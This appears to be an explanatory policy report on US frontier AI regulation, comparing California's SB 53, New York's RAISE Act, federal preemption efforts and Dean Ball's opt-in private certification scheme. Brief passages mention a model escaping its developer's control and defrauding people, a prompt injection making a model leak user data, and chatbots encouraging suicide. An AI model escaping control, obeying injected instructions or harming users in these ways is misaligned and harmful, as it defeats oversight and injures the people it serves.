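# Private certification of AI developers as an alternative to state mandates and federal preemption

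## State AI laws, federal preemption and private certification: the background

American lawmakers who want rules for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have argued mostly about who should write those rules. One camp wants states to keep passing binding laws, as California and New York have done. The other wants Congress to block such laws, usually with a national rule in their place. This displacement of state law by federal law is called *preemption*. If Congress barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models, for example, California could no longer enforce its statute on the subject. Private certification is a third proposal, in which a developer would volunteer for inspection by a government-licensed private body and get legal protection or public recognition in return.

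Supporters of federal preemption object mainly to the *patchwork*, meaning differing or conflicting state rules that one company must follow at the same time. In a minor case, a developer must report the same accident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. The volume of state lawmaking makes larger differences plausible. *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, put the number of AI bills before statehouses in 2026 at more than 1,500, after 150 became law in 2025. But such totals include many bills that don't affect frontier developers. The 276 enacted bills in the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* include state budgets that fund AI research and bans on AI-generated child abuse material. The two laws that matter most to the dispute, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, deal specifically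 with frontier developers.

### What California and New York require

SB 53 is the successor to SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the California legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models and would have made their developers liable for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, Newsom thought the bill too broad and poorly matched to risk. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, recounts that Newsom then convened a group of experts, and that Wiener based his second bill on their June 2025 report. The committee called the new bill narrower than SB 1047. It also quoted Newsom's veto message, which made a demand that supporters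 of private certification largely share: "any framework for effectively regulating AI needs to keep pace with the technology itself."

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of these large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". It describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion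 in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. With each new model, a large developer must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The act also protects whistleblowers. Fines run up to $1 million per violation and, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), only the attorney general can seek them.

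Under California's act, the developer supplies most of the standard it must meet. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the act has no procedure for approving frameworks in advance and does not require an outside audit. A developer must describe its approach to third-party assessment but does not have to commission one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents the law as a division of labor in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify what the companies claim. Public verification looks weak so far, and the report concedes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The fines are a weak substitute, since the maximum for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue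 threshold.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025 than in its final form. The earlier version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) and set maximum fines of $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Governor Kathy Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed it on December 19, 2025, having already agreed with lawmakers to rewrite it. The final version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies SB 53's thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and most of its publishing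 duties (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York kept some features of its own. Law firms, including Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), single out the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The larger difference may turn out to be a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office can write rules and add reporting duties, and the developers pay its costs. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, so filing it is closer to registering a business than to obtaining a safety license.

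In both states, a demanding bill gave way to a milder one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same pattern across the country up to June 2026, with the most ambitious bills failing and those that mirrored what companies already did becoming law. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, compares the two states' laws with a later one from Illinois and views the result favorably. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

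### Attempts at preemption in 2025

Critics of the state laws object more to the states' influence beyond their borders than to any single clause. Thierer, in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, counted almost 50 AI measures pending in California and more than 130 in New York, and argued that the two capitals "should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." Londono (2026), in the Cato Institute commentary *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a patchwork of rules proved costly and confusing for earlier digital technologies, and concludes that a federal framework is worth having only if it preempts state law.

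Congress came close to acting on this view in the summer of 2025, when its budget bill included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI developers. PYMNTS's *As Congress Considers a Ban On State AI Regs* (2025) described the ban in the same week that California and New York moved their own bills forward. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the ban in the Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise on a shorter version collapsed.

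Republican leaders in the House tried again late in the year, this time through the defense authorization bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so members attach measures to it that would struggle to pass on their own. The attempt failed, and the White House turned to executive action, which does not require a vote in Congress.

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its first stated reason is that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that burdens start-ups most. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and, as far as federal law allows, made states with laws on that list ineligible for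 part of a federal broadband grant. It also directed other agencies to consider similar conditions on their own grants.

None of this repeals a state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Under the Constitution, what overrides state law is the Constitution itself, a treaty, a federal statute, or a regulation that an agency issues under power from Congress. Each part of the order therefore depends on someone else:

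- The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law is unconstitutional or that existing federal law already preempts it.
- A state that loses grant money can do without it and keep its law.
- The Federal Communications Commission, which the order told to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, could preempt state rules only if a court agreed that Congress had given it authority over the subject.
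- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. A policy statement of this kind sets out the agency's reading of the statute, and courts are free to read the statute differently.

The order also directed two presidential advisers to draft a preemption statute for Congress to pass, which suggests the administration doubted that the order's other measures would be enough.

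The lawsuits' prospects are uncertain. One likely ground is the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts infer from Congress's power over trade between the states and use to strike down state laws that burden such trade excessively. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, risk violating this doctrine because they impose costs far beyond the state's borders. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. A precedent against their argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork sales although most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The order also asked the Commerce Department to identify laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.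 The First Amendment could therefore become another ground for challenging SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mostly require disclosure.

The order did not stop states from passing AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. In June 2026, Levy (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were increasingly passing AI laws, though more targeted ones than before, while Congress had stalled. Preemption was still up to Congress, where a bipartisan House draft would bar state laws on AI model development for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

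### Lawsuits and legal protection

SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which were written for frontier developers, both preserve people's rights and remedies under other law, so anyone harmed by an AI model can still try to sue the company that made it. For example, if a criminal used a model to break into a hospital's computers and shut them down, the hospital could try to sue the developer. Most private certification schemes offer developers some relief from such suits.

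*Tort liability* is the duty to compensate people for injury or loss caused by a wrongful act, and it arises mostly under state law. In the example, the hospital could sue the model's developer for the cost of the attack. To win a negligence claim, it would have to show that the developer fell below the *standard of care*, the level of caution that the law expects. The case might depend on whether a careful developer would have tested the model's hacking ability before release. Neither state act settles how much care is enough in such a suit, so a judge or jury would decide after the attack.

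A *safe harbor* protects those who meet stated conditions from certain legal claims. For instance, a legislature could provide that the hospital has no negligence claim against a developer that held a valid safety certificate at the time of the attack. SB 53 already has a related but narrower provision for incident reporting. California may designate a federal reporting standard as equivalent to its own, and a developer that chooses to follow the federal standard then satisfies the state rule too. If that developer breaks the federal standard, it violates California law.

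A *rebuttable presumption* gives the developer weaker protection. The court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise, so the hospital could still win with evidence such as internal messages in which engineers had warned of this kind of attack. The case may therefore go on through years of document requests, whereas the stronger protection would end it early even if there were evidence that a certified developer had been careless.

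### The third option

In the simplest form of private certification, a legislature creates or names a public authority that licenses private certifiers, audits them and can revoke their licenses. A developer that wants to be certified applies to a certifier, which checks the company's practices against a safety standard. If the developer passes, it receives legal protection through a safe harbor or a rebuttable presumption, or in some versions only public recognition. A developer that never applies, or leaves later, breaks no law and is subject to the ordinary legal rules if it is sued.

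The general idea is called private governance, and its voluntary form is opt-in certification. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in the White House and then joined OpenAI, set out the best-known version in spring 2025. California's SB 813 and several 2026 bills use similar mechanisms, and most of the 2026 bills call the certifier an independent verification organization (IVO). Either a state or Congress could enact such a scheme, so adopting one would not by itself settle the dispute over preemption.

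Its supporters make four claims:

1. Private experts would write better standards, and check them better, than a government agency could, and would revise them as the technology changed.
2. Developers would escape the patchwork, because one certificate would take the place of many state rules.
3. Legal protection is valuable enough that frontier developers would join without compulsion.
4. The standards would hold, even though certifiers would compete for the business of the companies they inspect.

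The four claims depend on one another. An excellent standard does little good if the riskiest developer declines it, and if every developer joined a lax scheme, the public would give up legal claims in exchange for very little safety. The evidence for each claim is also quite different, so the following sections describe Ball's design in detail and then test the claims in turn.

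## How Dean Ball's opt-in certification would work

Ball's interest in private certification developed from his work on liability law. In February 2025, he argued in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that tort law probably already applied to AI developers, even without a state liability bill. He weighed two bargains that might limit their exposure. Under the first, developers would get a safe harbor in exchange for accepting a central regulator, which could be private, like FINRA, the overseer of American securities brokers. Under the second, companies would get the safe harbor by following published best practices, but could still sell their products without it if they preferred their own methods. The certification scheme Ball proposed that spring combines private oversight with voluntary participation.

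Ball first published the proposal as a post in Hyperdimensional and then, in April 2025, as a longer paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. At the time he was a fellow at Fathom, a young nonprofit that promotes private governance of AI. He disclosed this in the post, added that Fathom might pursue state policy on the subject, and wrote that he had neither drafted nor reviewed any bill. In a post that October, Fathom called him a "Fathom Fellow".

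### The seven elements

Ball sets out the scheme in seven elements:

1. A legislature authorizes a government commission to license private certifiers. An applicant needs technical and legal credibility and must show that it is independent of the AI industry. Ball wants the commission to license several, so that they compete. He expects some to specialize, for example in open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.
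2. A developer may apply to any certifier or to none. The certifier publishes technical standards for safety and security, checks that the developer meets them, and audits it once a year. The developer can leave whenever it likes, but it then loses its legal protection.
3. In return for the certificate, the developer gets a safe harbor from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models.
4. The commission periodically audits each certifier and decides whether to renew its license.
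5. The safe harbor does not apply if the developer's conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent in the legal sense. Gross negligence is carelessness far worse than an ordinary lapse, so what the safe harbor forgives is ordinary negligence.
6. A certifier can withdraw a developer's protection if the developer stops complying.
7. The commission can revoke the license of a certifier that has itself been negligent, for instance by ignoring violations. Every developer that held a certificate from it then loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong.

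The certificate belongs to the company and covers all its models, including those used only internally, as well as its research practices and internal processes. Ball prefers this to certifying each model because developers now change their models almost weekly. He also distrusts laws that define the frontier by a technical threshold. Several such thresholds were set before "reasoning" models, which get much of their ability from extra training after the main run, and would have excluded these models even though they were clearly among the most advanced. SB 53 later used a threshold of computing operations too, but it counts this extra training toward the total.

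Ball leaves the content of the standards to the certifiers, but he thinks a governance system should encourage measures such as checking training data for security vulnerabilities, hardening models against prompts designed to get around their safeguards, monitoring use for illicit requests, and giving the government access to models for testing before release. The proposal wouldn't require certifiers to include any of these, so the commission could in principle license a certifier whose standard left out government testing, as long as it thought the certifier competent to apply that standard.

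### The licensing authority

The commission is the only public body in the scheme with power over the certifiers. In Ball's federal version, officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the head of the White House science office would hold fixed seats. Congress and the president would appoint the other members, ideally from universities and research organizations. States have no equivalent of those federal posts, so Ball suggests giving the fixed seats to the attorney general and the leaders of public research universities, with the governor and legislature appointing the rest. In the earlier post, he would have let a legislature give the commission's role to the attorney general instead.

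Ball would prefer a federal commission, because federal agencies have more of the relevant expertise and a single legal standard would apply nationwide. But he designed the scheme so that states could adopt it, since he thought Congress was unlikely to act soon.

The commission has a few strong powers. It can approve or reject a certifier's application, investigate certifiers and the developers they cover, and revoke licenses. When reviewing an application, it would assess whether the applicant has the technical ability to carry out the certification it proposes. Its priority in all its work would be preventing physical injury and property loss. Ball wants the statute to forbid all other considerations. For example, if legislators also wanted certifiers to address algorithmic bias, they would have to offer developers matching protection from civil rights suits.

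Ball would not give the commission a general power to write binding regulations for the industry. The New York office created by the RAISE Act has such a power over frontier developers. He cites mission creep and political interference, concerns that stem from a worry about lobbying. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and many others, and each group would have a reason to press a central regulator for rules that made AI products slower or less useful. One such rule might require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Lobbyists would have much less to gain from a commission that cannot write rules. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle these conflicts in the open.

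The commission must decide whether a certifier has been negligent, yet it has no safety standard of its own to judge by. Ball suggests that lawmakers could set targets later, once there is enough data on real harms. They might, for instance, count the incidents of injury or property damage that involved models from the companies each certifier covers. Until then, the commission would have to judge a certifier by the certifier's own standard or by a general sense of what careless inspection looks like. It could fairly easily catch a certifier that ignored its own rules, but it would find it harder to punish one that faithfully applied weak rules.

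### What the safe harbor covers

Ball narrowed the legal protection between the two versions. In the Hyperdimensional post, a certified developer gets a safe harbor from "all tort liability in that state". In the April paper, the protection covers only tort claims for harm that arose from a user's misuse of a frontier model. The table shows the difference for a certified developer that was careless, but not grossly so, in every row except the last. The comparison is based on a literal reading of "all" in the post.

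| Claim against the developer | Post | April paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues for negligence | Blocked | Blocked |
| A model escapes from the developer's internal tests and defrauds strangers, who sue | Blocked | Allowed |
| A visitor slips and falls at the developer's headquarters | Blocked | Allowed |
| A customer sues under a consumer protection statute | Allowed | Allowed |
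| A criminal misuses the model, and the developer had been grossly negligent | Allowed | Allowed |

The second row matters most for frontier developers because they use their strongest models inside the company before anyone else can. Ball thinks a developer should be responsible for what its own models do during this internal use, and that few people would disagree.

The case is harder when a model injures someone who was using it in the ordinary way. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who has also written with Ball on regulating AI firms, lists the first major batch of tort suits over general-purpose models in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Several concern people who killed themselves after long exchanges with a chatbot. Under Ball's wording, a chatbot that encourages suicide has malfunctioned rather than been misused, so the family could probably still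 sue. But the developer might argue that a user who talked the model past its safeguards was misusing it, and a court would have to decide whether that was so.

Courts would also still hear some plain cases of misuse, though the safe harbor would make them harder to prove. The hospital in the first row, for example, could allege that the developer had been grossly negligent. A judge or jury would presumably decide how careless the developer had been, looking at the same technical evidence as before, since Ball assigns that decision to no other body.

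Ball considers the full safe harbor ideal because it gives developers the strongest incentive to join. He also describes weaker forms. In one, full protection ends at a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that threshold, the developer would get only a rebuttable presumption or no protection. Because someone would have to estimate the damage before a trial, Ball would have the statute name a neutral third party to do it.

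The other variant replaces the safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption for all claims. Ball expects some developers would decline certification on those terms, but he thinks the scheme would survive, especially if it were federal law.

The choice between these forms matters because the full safe harbor applies no matter how large the harm. If terrorists used a certified developer's model to kill thousands of people, the victims' families would have no claim against a developer that had been merely careless. LawAI, a legal research institute, has warned that safe harbors are a risky strategy while the size of AI's dangers and the value of the safeguards remain so uncertain. A threshold partly answers that objection because developers could still be sued over the largest losses, but it leaves them exposed to the claims they probably fear most.

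### An example: Ganthropic and BlopenAI

In his Hyperdimensional post, Ball illustrates the scheme with two invented developers, Ganthropic and BlopenAI, and an invented certifier, the AI Regulatory Organization (ARO). Both developers already hold ARO certificates when his story begins, but the earlier steps follow from the seven elements. ARO would apply to the licensing authority, describe its standards and audit methods, and receive a license. Ganthropic and BlopenAI would compare certifiers, choose ARO, and show that they met its published standard. Both would then have the safe harbor, and ARO would audit them each year.

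ARO has a reputation for being lax. Ganthropic has less computing power to spare than BlopenAI, and ARO has quietly agreed to overlook a few shortcomings. Suppose one is the lack of a defense against a well-known prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the model will read. Reliable defenses exist but use a lot of computing power. An honest audit would have found the gap, and ARO could have withdrawn Ganthropic's protection until the company fixed it.

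Ganthropic then releases a new model without the defense. An attacker uses the prompt injection to make the model hand over all the user data in its working memory, and steals the data of hundreds of millions of people. Several state attorneys general investigate together and discover the handshake deals. ARO loses its license, and every company it certified loses the safe harbor. BlopenAI, which has done nothing wrong, can look for another certifier, but Ganthropic may struggle to find one willing to take the risk.

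Ball wrote this story for the broader safe harbor, and it fits the April version less well. The people whose data was stolen would be suing over a product flaw that an outsider exploited. Ball's seven elements refer to misuse "by others", which could include the attacker, but his detailed account of the protection refers to misuse by users, which might not. If the narrower reading is right, Ganthropic was never protected against these claims. It would probably have lost any protection it did have, because a secret agreement to skip a safeguard looks deceitful or grossly negligent.

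The effects on BlopenAI are clearer and rather harsh. Until it finds a new certifier, it faces ordinary negligence claims over any misuse of its models. Neither version of the proposal specifies whether it would also lose protection for harm that occurred before ARO lost its license. If so, one corrupt certifier could expose an honest developer to years of old claims. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument. He intends the shared penalty to discourage developers from choosing a certifier known to be lenient, though it might not.

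### Why Ball wants fewer of these cases in court

In spring 2025, Ball thought the common law, the body of law that judges build up case by case, was a poor way to govern the misuse of frontier models. He has since changed his view of it. His paper mainly argues that AI is a *platform technology*, a foundation for other activity, like electricity or the telephone network. Someone who loses money to a telephone scam cannot sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay for a fire started by its badly maintained lines, but not for what a customer did with the electricity. In Ball's view, these technologies have so many uses that holding a provider liable for every misuse would make it pay for the harms of civilization in general.

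The comparison supports only part of Ball's scheme. As he notes, many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country. His scheme would let a frontier developer decline regulation and operate under ordinary liability law, an option a power company does not have.

He also thinks AI strains the foreseeability test in negligence law, which generally requires that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The ways to misuse a railroad are limited, but intelligence is involved in everything people do, so it is hard to name a harm that the maker of artificial intelligence could *not* have foreseen. Ball asks the reader to imagine a world of apelike humans, one of whom finds a spring whose water gives full human intelligence and starts selling the water. He doubts that the seller should be liable for everything anyone then does with that intelligence.

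Without legislation, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first real safety standards, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived. Ball objects in Hyperdimensional that they would have to rule on questions that divide the world's leading experts. Fathom adds that a juror might have to judge whether the safety tests a company chose ten years earlier were reasonable, and by then the answer would be of little use to developers deciding what to do next.

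Ramakrishnan offers the main counterargument. He agrees that a developer should not pay for every misuse of its models, such as when a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. But the developer would have to pay for that theft only under a general rule of strict liability, which ignores how careful the defendant was, and he expects virtually all courts to reject such a rule. Under negligence law, which is more flexible, a judge can stop a whole class of misuse claims before they reach a jury by ruling that the defendant owed no duty of care in that situation. Courts have held, for instance, that car dealers have no duty to find out whether their customers have valid driver's licenses.

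This answers the story of the spring well, since a court could protect the seller without a new statute. It answers Ball's complaint about uncertainty less well, because developers would learn the limits of their duty one ruling at a time. Other scholars give tort law a larger role than Ramakrishnan does. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability has the advantage of dealing directly with the central problem, the risks that developers impose on other people.

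Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that the threat of a lawsuit encourages a developer to keep quiet if it discovers an unlikely but very serious danger that is expensive to fix and unknown outside the company. In the Hyperdimensional post, Ball argues that the company stays quiet so that it can later tell the court that the danger was not foreseeable. Ramakrishnan finds this incentive "quite disturbing" because society depends on these companies to discover the risks. He concludes that the law must *require* developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must empower independent inspectors, either officials or private firms, to check that they do. The argument supports outside inspection, but it doesn't show that inspection should be voluntary or that developers should get legal protection in return.

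### How the scheme differs from regulatory markets

The idea of a licensed market in oversight comes largely from *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), which Ball names among his largest sources of inspiration. Hadfield and Clark circulated a first version in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which Ball notes in a footnote is one of the companies his proposal would cover.

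In Hadfield and Clark's model, the government requires companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. A company can choose its regulator and switch to another. The government also decides what the oversight must achieve. Regulators keep their licenses only if they can show that their methods achieve it, and the government can suspend, restrict or revoke the license of one that fails.

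Their example for frontier models is the risk that someone will use one to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. An expert group would license the testers under a general principle, roughly that their work must justify high confidence that a model would not significantly help such a person. The testers could invent their own methods. The expert group would keep evaluating them and make the principle more specific as it learned.

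Ball keeps Hadfield and Clark's licensed, competing private regulators but makes participation voluntary and, at least at the outset, drops the government's safety target. Hadfield and Clark want the government to set how well the public must be protected, so that private regulators compete only on cost and efficiency. Ball lists technical standards among the things certifiers would compete on, so a developer could shop for a different level of safety as well as for a cheaper or faster way to reach the same one.

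Ball defends the voluntary design as an experiment. Some people believe that ordinary tort law reduces harm better than any certifier would, and with less interference. Ball would let developers compare the two systems and choose. Their choices would show which system developers prefer, but people whom a misused model might injure would have no say, and they could reasonably prefer the other system. The choices would also depend on how much developers fear tort liability. Anton Leicht, a policy writer who broadly likes the proposal, objects in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that it works only while tort law is bad enough that companies want to escape it, which gives the proposal's supporters a reason to leave tort law unreformed.

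## The case that private experts would oversee AI better than a government agency

Ball devotes a section of the April paper to the weaknesses of a central government regulator. His argument, with some additions from other supporters of private standards, is that AI changes faster than agencies can write rules, legislatures underfund agencies, and a single regulator attracts lobbying from every industry that AI threatens. On this view, private bodies hire experts and adopt technology faster, developers share secrets more readily with a neutral private body, and competing bodies discover better methods.

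Some of these points would apply to almost any government agency. Others mainly concern the current US agency, a small office in the Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and recently took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### AI changes faster than rulemaking

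Ball estimates that the efficiency of AI algorithms improves by around 400 percent a year, while computing also gets cheaper. A capability that only a rich laboratory can afford today would therefore cost about a tenth as much within 12 months, and many more people could misuse it. Meanwhile, a federal agency that wants to bind companies usually has to publish a draft rule, take comments, answer them and defend the result in court. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, add that a precise technical rule gives developers clear guidance but goes out of date sooner than a vague one.

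The premise holds for binding rules, but much of an overseer's work isn't rulemaking. An agency with the right powers can test a model, publish the results or inspect a company's records without writing a new regulation each time. Under SB 53, the developer itself writes the framework that a public inspector would check.

The executive branch can also move quickly. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The paper cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this sort of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rules.

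The government was fast here because it skipped the steps that let outsiders object. A private certifier would be fast for much the same reason, since it could change its standard without a comment period. Mueller and Yoo accept that the mechanisms that make a body answer to the public often slow it down.

### Private bodies hire experts and adopt technology faster

Hiring is the weaker half of this premise, and Ball hardly relies on it. In a footnote, he grants that fixed pay scales and long hiring processes can hinder recruitment, but notes that the American and British AI safety institutes had by most accounts "staffed themselves ably". He therefore leaves recruitment off his list of problems specific to government.

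The British case supports his view. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. US government pay is an obstacle, though probably not a decisive one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, budgets for technical staff at a federal salary of about $195,000. It thinks senior researchers would need more than the ordinary pay scale allows, and points to special hiring authorities that permit higher salaries.

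The federal center's more visible trouble has been keeping a director. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the government hired a director in April and fired that person within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the center's parent agency, is now filling in. Pay scales and slow hiring don't explain why the first director was fired so quickly.

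Ball's point about technology is stronger. He doubts that anyone can oversee AI without using AI, and agencies tend to adopt new tools late. Even an agency that caught up with the last decade's technology, such as cloud computing, would probably not lead in using this decade's. Events in the spring of 2026 lend this view some support. According to IFP, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release, although the model was much better at carrying out such attacks than earlier models.

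But an agency can use private expertise without giving up its authority. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how the federal center and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed a chemistry test called DualChem under a joint research agreement. The government chose the subject, Scale supplied the expertise in building tests, and experts assembled 600 questions whose answers could be used for harmless or dangerous purposes. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models, which got about half the questions right, while the best got about two-thirds. More worryingly, models that identified a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases.

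Scale is a private company doing technical work that the government might have done more slowly, but nobody had to license it to grant legal protection. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions itself.

### Legislatures underfund agencies

Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties support the controls, yet the bureau has lacked the money to enforce them properly and works with outdated computer systems. Ball infers that Congress might also underfund an AI regulator, even a well-designed and popular one.

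The federal center fits this prediction. The Associated Press puts the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In May 2026, IFP estimated the cost of a center that could do all the work the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it, and the cost of a minimal version. The administration had already asked Congress for an increase, which *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) set out for the agency's advisers in June.

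| Budget | Dollars per year |
| --- | --- |
| The center's allocation from Congress, 2026 | $10 million |
| The same, with its share of a government technology loan | $15 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal center | $26 million |
| The administration's request for 2027 | $28 million |
| The British institute, from the Associated Press comparison | About $80 million |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped center | $84 million |

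According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the center probably needs close to $100 million. His bill to put the center into law passed a House committee in June.

The center's staff must also be small. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST lists 93 positions for all its AI work, including the center's, and requests 34 more. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people.

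Ball expects private certifiers to do better because philanthropists already want to support AI governance. Their interest doesn't show what budget any certifier actually has. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the main private evaluators of frontier models. IFP looked at both METR and the British institute to estimate how many support staff the center would need, which suggests that the work takes a similar kind of organization in either sector.

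Private evaluators also have gaps that money alone wouldn't fill. Ball and staff from all three evaluators were among the co-authors of a January 2026 paper on outside audits, though not every author endorsed every claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. It describes the top two levels as not yet feasible, including the highest, which would rule out serious deception by the company. Most outside assessors see only public information and products. Those with more access usually work under one-off contracts, and the developer can influence when they test, what they examine and what they publish. The field also needs more auditors and better protection of their independence, including ways to pay them that make them less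 dependent on the company they inspect. Even a good audit can become misleading within days or weeks as models change, so Ball's scheme would need continuous monitoring between annual audits.

Legislatures also know how to fix underfunding. The New York office that oversees frontier developers charges them for its costs, so it doesn't depend on general tax revenue the way the federal center does. Congress can also spend heavily on technology controls. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November proposal, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, would give $414.2 million to the export-control bureau, Ball's own example of an underfunded agency. That is about 40 times what the AI center gets.

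### A single regulator attracts lobbying

Ball takes this premise from *public choice*, a branch of economics that studies a government agency as a collection of people with their own interests: officials who write the rules, politicians who supervise them and lobbyists who want something from both. Its best-known warning is about *regulatory capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. This can happen without bribery, because officials who depend on a company to explain a complicated technology will find it hard not to defer to the company's view of the risks.

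Ball worries less about capture by AI developers than about lobbying by the professions and industries that AI threatens, the concern that shaped his licensing commission. He thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. He also objects that a central regulator would be a monopoly, and he argues that Americans distrust monopolies in nearly every other market yet assume that only the government can supply regulation.

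One problem with this argument against an agency is that lobbyists can seek protectionist rules without one. Ball's own example of such a rule, mandatory review of AI output by a licensed professional, comes from a bill in the Nevada Senate. He prefers to have these fights in a legislature, but private certification would still remove only the agency as a target for lobbyists.

How much lobbying an agency attracts depends on what it may do. Congress could limit an agency to physical injury and property loss, as Ball would limit his commission. A teachers' union, for example, would have little to gain from lobbying an office that only finds out whether a model helps people make weapons.

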